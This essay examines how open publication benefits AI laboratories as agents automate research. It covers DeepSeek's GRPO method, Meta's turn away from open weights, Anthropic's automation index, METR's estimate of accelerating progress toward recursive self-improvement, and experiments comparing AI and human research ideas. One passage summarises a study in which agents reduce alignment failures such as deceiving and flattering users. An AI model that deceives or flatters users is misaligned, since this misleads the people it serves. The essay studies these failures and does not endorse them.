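### DeepSeek's methods in other developers' models

Following a single published idea gives more direct evidence of who benefits from openness. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with its weights and a paper describing its training method.

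The central method, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier, is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and a program checks each answer. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to a score for each answer:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

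Suppose the model gives 16 answers, 4 of them correct, and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Comparing answers with one another removes the need to train a second large model to judge them. Trained with this method and no worked examples of reasoning, an experimental version of R1 improved from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult mathematics competition. The paper also described two approaches that failed. DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code.

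Other developers soon built on DeepSeek's paper. Within days, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the missing data and code. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, an improved version of the method. Their first attempt with GRPO had scored only 30 points on the same competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same base model. After several changes they reached 50 points in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and they published their code and data. DeepSeek's paper had therefore left out important details, but it also led a competitor to improve the method and publish the improvement, which DeepSeek could then use.

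DeepSeek's later work spread in the same way. In the autumn of 2025 it published a technique called sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long documents by having the model use only a selection of the earlier text. Z.ai, a Chinese competitor, used the technique in GLM-5, released in February 2026, and credited DeepSeek. According to CAISI, a later model in that series, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, ahead of DeepSeek's own models.

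It is much harder to find out what the closed laboratories took from DeepSeek, because they do not publish their training methods. Their researchers could read the R1 paper as soon as it appeared, but OpenAI may not have needed it. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. If he was right, OpenAI's secrecy delayed a capable competitor by only a few months. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately for R1. Outsiders cannot tell how much DeepSeek discovered itself and how much it learned from OpenAI's products.

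Any list of who reused DeepSeek's work will consist mostly of open developers, because they are the ones who disclose what they used. Closed laboratories might have benefited as much or more, since they had the computing power to try the ideas at a larger scale.

### Meta's change of policy

Meta used to be the best-known American company that released the weights of its leading models, the Llama series. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave his business reasons for this. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed models, and he expected outside developers to improve the software around Llama. Unlike its closed competitors, Meta did not make its money from selling access to models. He also thought the field was so competitive that Meta would not give up a large lead by giving away one model.

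By July 2025, Zuckerberg was more cautious about open releases. He told investors that Meta would keep releasing leading open models, but not everything it built. He said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and he wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. He also said more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and kept its weights closed.

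Zuckerberg's reasons concern competitors, safety and what outsiders can do with a large model. His point about size suggests that he expected less in return from outside developers because they lacked computing power. He did not say that Meta's own agents could now do their work. He gave these reasons nine months before Muse Spark came out, so they explain Meta's policy better than its decision about that model.

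An analysis by the research firm RedMonk, described in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, suggests that some developers may also have closed their models because it is unclear how open ones pay for themselves. Nvidia can release models to sell more chips, and Alibaba and Google can use them to attract cloud customers. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no such business. Moonshot attached stricter licence terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2, and even Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest recent Qwen model. Chinese developers may therefore become less open too.

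Muse Spark scores 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 130.6 for Llama 4 Scout, a small open-weight model that Meta released a year earlier. But Meta also reorganised its AI research and hired many new researchers during that year, so the improvement is not evidence that secrecy helped.

### What a country gains from sharing

A company may benefit from no longer publishing its research even when publishing would be better for its country. Suppose the leading firm publishes a training method and loses 4 units of value to competitors, while nine other groups in the same country gain 1 unit each. The country is then 5 units better off. If groups in a rival country also gain 8 units, the government's preference should depend on how much it minds the rival's gain. If it doesn't mind at all, it should want the firm to publish. If it counts each unit the rival gains as a unit lost, publishing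 is a net loss of 3 units. Publishing breaks even if the government counts each unit of the rival's gain as a loss of about 0.6 units.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that the United States needs open-weight models of its own because developers who want a model they can download and modify increasingly start with a Chinese one. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, Chinese models' share of use by companies rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to figures in @IT. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, but they include many of the developers who would build on an open model.

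The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe to publish, and no threat to the companies' trade secrets. The institute admits that few models would meet all these conditions. The plan would give American developers better models to build on, but it would do less for researchers who want to improve training methods, because laboratories would not have to publish theirs.

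The argument against openness is that rivals can use whatever a country publishes. Delaney and Acharya describe the unreleased models of American laboratories as the country's greatest technological advantage, and warn that a trailing rival could take the lead by stealing them. Publishing the methods behind those models would give a rival part of what it would otherwise have to steal. AISI points out that releasing weights also lets users remove a model's safeguards.

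The United States may currently benefit from both Chinese openness and its own secrecy. Its closed laboratories can read DeepSeek's papers and study its models while revealing little in return. This advantage will last only as long as Chinese developers keep publishing.

If both countries use a method that doubles what each chip can do, the country with more chips gains more effective computing power, but the ratio between the two stays the same. If the leading country keeps the method secret, it doubles its relative advantage. The domestic benefit of sharing the method also depends on whether other groups have enough chips to use it. If automation concentrates research in one or two companies that own most of the chips, the nine other groups in the example will gain very little, and the country will have much the same reason to keep the method secret as the company that found it.

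## Measurements of how far laboratories have automated their research

Agents can replace researchers outside the laboratories only to the extent that they do the research, so it matters how much of it they do now. As Anthropic points out, public tests of AI models measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one. Measuring that requires evidence from inside a company. The best such evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's is much more detailed.

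### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index measuring the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under a person's supervision (AL4 on the automation scale). That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model may rate work by similar models too highly, or it may miss help from a researcher that left no written record. Outsiders can't check for either problem unless they see what the models rated.

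Because the index counts only tasks above a threshold, it can also make progress look more sudden than it was. Suppose 30 of a laboratory's 100 tasks are just short of AL4. A slightly better model could raise all 30 to AL4, moving the index from 0% to 30% although daily work had barely changed. The index also doesn't measure speed. A task that Claude leads might take a tenth as long as before or just as long. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) Todd's projection has a weak basis because it relies on a rise over only six months.

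OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of the tasks in that range unaided, and the share is lower still if many attempts failed. OpenAI wants to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

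Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Without the exact starting point, outsiders cannot tell whether agents now use a small part of the company's research computing power or most of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

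METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic showed METR's staff test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, its spending on running agents, internal surveys, and records of which employees had produced which advances. METR also interviewed about 15 people on topics agreed in advance. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share with METR.

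Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence they could publish was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

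METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training computing power faster than before. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that a burst of hiring, a supply of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR tentatively estimated that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

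The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the research itself. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional 1, and without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI accounts for only 0.24 of the additional 0.3. People also remain involved in most of the work. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

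Anthropic does not yet run most of its research on its own AI systems, and OpenAI's account does not describe doing so either. Both companies have people who use agents heavily. Any change so far in what the companies need from outsiders is a response to this heavy use by people, and might not predict well what would happen if agents also chose the research directions.

### What the doubling depends on

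METR's estimate depends on which models it counts. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. thezvi says that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate. A single jump might come from one discovery, while a lasting rise in pace suggests that the company has changed how it works. Outsiders cannot test the models whose scores best distinguish these two possibilities.

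Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, and that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. One possible reason for the lower figure, based on METR's own list of limitations, is that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. For example, if Anthropic gained 10 points a year then and gains 19 now, its speed-up would be 1.9. But if a typical laboratory had been gaining 13 points a year, Anthropic's present pace would be only about 1.5 times the normal one. Some of the doubling would then be Anthropic catching up with the field, which a company can do partly by learning from other companies' work.

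METR also warned that the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could exaggerate progress on messier work. But the index has sometimes understated how much new models changed what people could do in practice, and some of the growth rates METR looked at had recently risen again. Using METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

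### What Anthropic kept back

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication. Rodriguez says the cuts included most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and thezvi says they included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The published version includes METR's conclusion that nothing obvious would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it doesn't explain why METR thought so or why its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

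ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish explained the redactions. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

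Both reasons concern the harm to Anthropic or the world if others learned its methods. Neither implies that Anthropic no longer benefits from other people's ideas. If anything, the redactions suggest that outside ideas are still valuable to laboratories with good agents. Anthropic's main competitors have such agents too, and if those agents could quickly rediscover whatever Anthropic knew, there would be little to protect. But this argument applies only to ideas from a frontier laboratory, and does not show that Anthropic would gain as much from a university's ideas.

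The redactions also limited what Anthropic could gain from criticism. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to interpret it as a whole. More readers might have helped them do so. METR acknowledges that the public must instead rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

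Even one outside reader can improve what a company tells the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the public and private versions of an August report by Anthropic. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could make this correction without revealing anything about how Anthropic trains its models.

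Anthropic's safety policy treats the factor of 2 as a threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

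Anthropic agreed a few days later. In a filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. But because the determination is partly a forecast, it adds less to METR's measurement than it might seem to.

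### From twelve times to twice as fast

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the company's test scores show. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those who used the most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Part of a company's work can run 12 times as fast while the whole runs only about twice as fast. If a research project takes 100 hours and agents speed up 55 of them by a factor of 12, those 55 hours shrink to about 4.6, the other 45 don't change, and the project takes about 49.6 hours. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole.

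| Share of the work that agents speed up | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6 times | 1.8 times |
| 55% | 12 times | 2.0 times |
| 55% | Unlimited | 2.2 times |
| 75% | 12 times | 3.2 times |
| 90% | 12 times | 5.7 times |

With 55% of the work automated, making the agents instantaneous would raise the project's speed only from 2.0 to 2.2 times the original. Automating 75% of the work would speed it up far more. The 45 hours of work not automated take up about 91% of the shortened project, so anyone who could reduce them, inside or outside the laboratory, would be much more valuable than before.

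These figures illustrate the law and do not estimate what happened at Anthropic, because 55% is just the share that makes the total about two. The figure of 12 is unreliable too. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one employee is not a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May on similar grounds. Benchmark progress also differs from the speed of work. If improvements get harder to find, researchers might have to work three times as fast to raise scores twice as fast. But a single good discovery could raise scores without anyone working faster.

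Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used code output to estimate how much AI had sped up research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, this would mean 8 times as many projects. Researchers are more likely to have used some of the additional code for work they used to skip, such as extra tests, so the gain in research should be smaller. In every standard economic model Kwa tried, a researcher's output still more than doubled. This result assumes that each line is as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before, which is doubtful when agents write most of them. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

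What outsiders could contribute depends on which parts of the work are slow. At Anthropic, one slow part is human review of the code that Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Outsiders can hardly help with that while the code is secret. If Anthropic published a component, other users would find some of its errors but might take longer than the company's own reviewers.

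Another part is probably waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models. A laboratory short of chips would gain most from a paper reporting that an approach had already failed, or from a test that uses little computing power to predict the result of a large experiment. Universities could supply both if they worked on models similar enough to the laboratory's.

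Deciding which questions are worth asking may also be slow. If agents are poor at this and the laboratory has few people, a good idea from elsewhere would save more time than it used to, because agents could carry it out within days. But if the laboratory already has more good ideas than it can test, the idea would have to wait. The published measurements don't show which situation Anthropic or OpenAI is in.

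### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A laboratory whose own agents kept making it faster would need outsiders less each year, so it matters whether the doubling at Anthropic is the start of such a process. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback loop between algorithms and models sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per gain in efficiency > 1

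The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast the effort spent on them grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year. The third number is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch index, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. To satisfy the condition, each point gained would then have to make research at least 15% more productive.

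Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the gains engineers report that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is therefore about 0.6, which means that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the resulting better models make research about 1.5 times as productive. Research would have to become twice as productive to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

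This is consistent with METR's finding that progress had doubled, because a feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up research and Anthropic is still adding chips and staff. The two results are not fully independent, since Cunningham and another of the economists work at METR, which also helped pay for the study. The 9% figure relies on the same kind of self-report that METR distrusts, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. If each point of capability now adds 15%, the condition may already hold.

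The threshold could be higher than 15%. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of computing power it uses for coding agents suggests that research effort has recently more than tripled each year. If effort quadrupled while algorithmic efficiency tripled, each unit of effort would produce less, and the threshold would rise to about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues could not settle this because no laboratory has published how much of its research budget it spends on running agents.

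They also distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to work. METR measured its doubling on well-specified tasks, which are closer to the narrow kind. A laboratory could thus become very fast at tuning its own training while progressing at an ordinary pace in medicine or law, where answers are harder to check. It would still need outsiders who know those fields, even if it no longer needed help with its algorithms.

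### Outside ideas in the figures

None of these measurements shows how much of a laboratory's progress drew on work done elsewhere. Suppose a Claude agent finds a university group's paper, adapts the method overnight and improves the training of the next model. Anthropic's index might count a task that Claude led, and the new model's test scores would rise. An analyst comparing the company's pace with what it would have been without agents would credit the gain to AI and not to the university, because people might have taken two months to do the same work or never have read the paper.

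A good deal of the 80% that METR attributes to AI could therefore be faster learning from outsiders. In terms of absorptive capacity theory, agents may have increased the share of outside knowledge that Anthropic can use. The figures would be much the same whether a laboratory's agents had made it rely more on outsiders or had replaced those outsiders.

The same gap affects the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth in algorithmic efficiency by the growth in research effort, without separating what a laboratory discovered from what it borrowed. If half of the growth in a laboratory's efficiency came from ideas published elsewhere, and that supply did not change as its own models improved, the return to its own research would be 0.5 instead of 1. Each point of capability would then have to make research about 31% more productive,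 instead of 15%, for the laboratory to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish data including staff numbers, spending on computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produced, but they do not ask how many of those advances started outside the company.

Laboratories could record whether each idea came from an employee, an agent, a published paper, a competitor's product or a new colleague's previous job. Anthropic already keeps track of which employees produced which advances, so it could add the source of each idea. Comparing the share of ideas from each source from year to year would show whether outside sources were becoming less important. The records would miss some borrowing, since people forget where they first heard an idea. Agents make this problem worse, because an agent may propose a technique it learned from thousands of papers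 in training, and nobody could trace which ones.

A laboratory could test how much recent outside research helps its agents by giving two groups of them the same research problem and computing power, letting only one group read papers published after the agents' training ended, and comparing how far each got. The difference would directly estimate the value of a year or so of new outside work to a laboratory with those agents. It would still understate the value of openness, because both groups would have learned from earlier outside work during training.

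## Experiments on AI-generated ideas and human ideas

Researchers have already run smaller versions of that test, giving only some agents access to published work. Other experiments have compared ideas from AI systems with ideas from people. Their results are easy to misread, because an agent can beat a person by using a method from someone else's paper. A laboratory whose agents win may still depend on outsiders for much of the knowledge its agents use.

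### Ideas before and after anyone tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers to each propose one idea for a better way to prompt language models. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for related papers and proposed ideas on the same seven topics, including mathematics and social bias. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style to hide its origin, and 79 researchers reviewed the ideas blind.

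On average, the reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8. They saw no clear difference in feasibility. But the agent did not choose especially well among its own ideas. When Si picked from them by hand, the overall score rose from 4.9 to 5.3, compared with 4.7 for the human ideas.

The people probably did not offer their best work. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. A laboratory that reads published papers sees the ideas people thought worth months of effort, so the contest understated what outsiders have to offer. The reviewers also agreed only 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best and which were among the worst, compared with 50% by chance.

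A year later, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers to carry out. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
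|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The follow-up therefore shows that the AI ideas had looked better than they were, but leaves open whether the human ideas were better.

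Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and a current one might propose ideas that hold up better when tested. The bigger change is that agents could do the 103 hours of work. If they can try an idea in a day, a laboratory can tolerate many bad ideas, provided each test needs little computing power and the results show which ideas worked.

### When a test score picks the winner

Both conditions held in an experiment described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, or ways in which AI models don't behave as people intend, including deceiving users, flattering them and helping with harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to find a training method that would reduce it in a small open-weight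 model.

Each agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The score came from several public tests and measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed. For example, a model that went from 40% to 70% on a test had closed half the gap. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

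The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on a test the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They may have weakened the small models' ability to follow detailed instructions, which dropped in all ten cases, although each drop was small enough to be due to chance.

For comparison, 28 people who had published on these failures developed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, each person spending up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for two full days would cost roughly $960, at about $4 an hour per agent, not counting the chips they used for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

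Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best method was the highest scorer of about 150. Picking the highest scorer also inflates its score. If every method's true score were 50 and the measurements had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 150 would appear to score about 55, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, about 52. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. But an idea can score zero because it misses just one of the tests, which a person might have fixed on a second attempt.

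Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs by giving the agents one of the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups had plenty of human ideas, however, because all the agents could read a survey of published methods that four other agents had compiled beforehand. The result is therefore not strong evidence that a laboratory with good agents no longer needs outsiders' ideas. In the example Chen and colleagues give for deception, the best human idea and the best AI method share a central mechanism, which is to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Both cite the same earlier papers on that mechanism.

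The agents had replaced an expert's private advice but not the public literature. Other researchers had also published the tests, without which the agents would have had nothing to improve. Stronger models might find good methods faster, but they would have the same problem with a failure that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### Research questions without a score

The same model did badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model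 usage, further credit for chips, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty machines. They had started from hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped these after weak tests on small or artificial datasets and wrote papers about what had not worked. In the project on personalities, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

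The agents were in a position similar to that of a laboratory whose competitors have stopped publishing. They could read everything in the field except the one paper that answered their question, and in six days they could not work out what it contained. If the paper had been published first, they could have read the answer. The paper was valuable because somebody had spent months finding out which ideas were worth pursuing and had run convincing tests of them. Its starting ideas were not what made it valuable, since the agents had similar ones.

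Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The authors had spent far longer on their papers than the agents had, and used many more chips. Some of the lead researchers, including Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. However, the agents used less than half of their $3,000 budget, so more money probably would not have helped.

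Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own software. The model found a real dataset, whereas Claude had relied mainly on artificial ones, but it made most of the same mistakes and spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days. The group could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Outside tests like this one may therefore not show what Anthropic's own agents can do.

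Some results are more favourable, but they rely on AI reviewers. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that worked on 49 problems from papers highlighted at ICML, another leading conference. Two AI reviewing tools accepted nearly half of the system's papers. One was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Kirgis and colleagues found to be the most lenient tool they used. This tool had recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human experts later rejected. The 49 problems also came from published research, so people had already judged them worth solving.

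In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent had to find its own questions and wrote five papers about them. AI reviewers rated the papers at or just below the standard for a conference workshop, but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low ratings for novelty and generality. A person wrote the one or two sentences that told the agent which area to work in, and changing them changed the kind of research it did, so the agent did not choose its questions entirely by itself.

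How much this weakness matters depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to. He thinks the field mostly advances when people make a working system larger, see what breaks and fix it. He admits that progress would be slower without new insights, and names the transformer as one of the rare ideas that changed the field.

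But if gains are as concentrated in a few discoveries as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a laboratory could automate nearly all its daily work and still lose a great deal by missing one idea from elsewhere. Clark's argument is stronger for a laboratory that expects most of its progress to come from larger training runs. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

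### What agents gain from published ideas

The clearest way to measure how much a published idea helps an agent is to compare the agent's results with and without it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) makes this comparison using a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3. Each new record came with its code and an explanation, so the competition produced a list of ideas known to have worked.

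Zhao and colleagues made 19 tasks out of these records. In each, an agent received the code for one record and had to match the next. It might get no hint, a sketch of the changed code, a description in words, a summary like a short paper, or a combination of these. Its result was the share of the human improvement that it recovered:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

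If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one 8 minutes, and the agent reached 9.2 minutes, it recovered 0.8 minutes of the 2-minute improvement, or 40%.

Without hints, none of the agents averaged more than 20%. The best result with hints was 46%, from OpenAI's o3-mini with all three. Knowing what people had discovered therefore more than doubled the best result, but even with a full explanation, no agent got halfway. o3-mini reached 40% or more with the code sketch alone, but only 12% to 25% with the paper-like summary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, did better with the summary than with the sketch in four of the five setups. DeepSeek-R1 usually did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs.

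In a further test, o3-mini had to build on its own code instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second, and none of the third, as its small failures accumulated. When it started from the human code, it recovered about 60% of the second improvement. Each newly published human record would have let it start again from working code, so an agent in this position benefits from outsiders' code as well as their ideas.

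These models are now far out of date. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company Prime Intellect reported in 2026 that agents had beaten its human baseline in the same competition through large-scale automated search. But the value of publication to an agent is the gap between its results with and without hints, and better models could widen or narrow that gap. Suppose a current agent recovers 95% with hints. Publication is worth 15 points to it if it recovers 80% without them, and 55 points, about twice as much as in 2025, if it recovers 40%. Measuring the gap today would require a new experiment with unpublished improvements, because newer models have probably seen the old records in training.

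Some experiments from 2026 compare agents with and without access to the literature. *PACE* (2026) describes an agent that tried to prove mathematical results without the web, with a frozen collection of abstracts from before a cutoff date, or with the live web. The abstracts alone improved all three measures of its proofs, and the live web improved them further. But with the live web the agent could find the published solution, so the result with the frozen collection is better evidence that older work helps an agent find something new.

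Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on flattery. Without the survey of published methods, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. The researchers removed only one part at a time, so agents without the internet would still have had the survey, agents without the survey could still search the web, and no group worked without outside knowledge. They also ran each condition only once. The complete system closed 29.4% of the gap in this comparison but 23.3% in another, a difference nearly as large as some of the effects the researchers were trying to measure.

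Publishing more than a paper may help agents further. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing papers with packages that contain the code, the raw results and a record of the approaches that failed. With these packages, agents' success at reproducing research rose from 57.4% to 64.4%, and their accuracy in answering questions about it rose from 72.4% to 93.7%. The much smaller gain in reproduction suggests that missing information was only part of the agents' difficulty.

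Agents are limited by the research they can access. In the experiments behind *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), groups of agents found both their problems and their techniques in the papers they had collected. Papers they couldn't access, whether because of a paywall or for another reason, contributed nothing. The agents did search across more fields than the people running the project could. A laboratory with such agents could use published work from fields in which it employs nobody.

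### Whether agents' ideas are too alike

The complements model depends on outsiders having ideas that a laboratory's own agents would not produce, and agents do repeat themselves. For the 2024 contest, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 ideas on each topic. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, even though they had given the model the titles of its earlier ideas and asked it not to repeat them.

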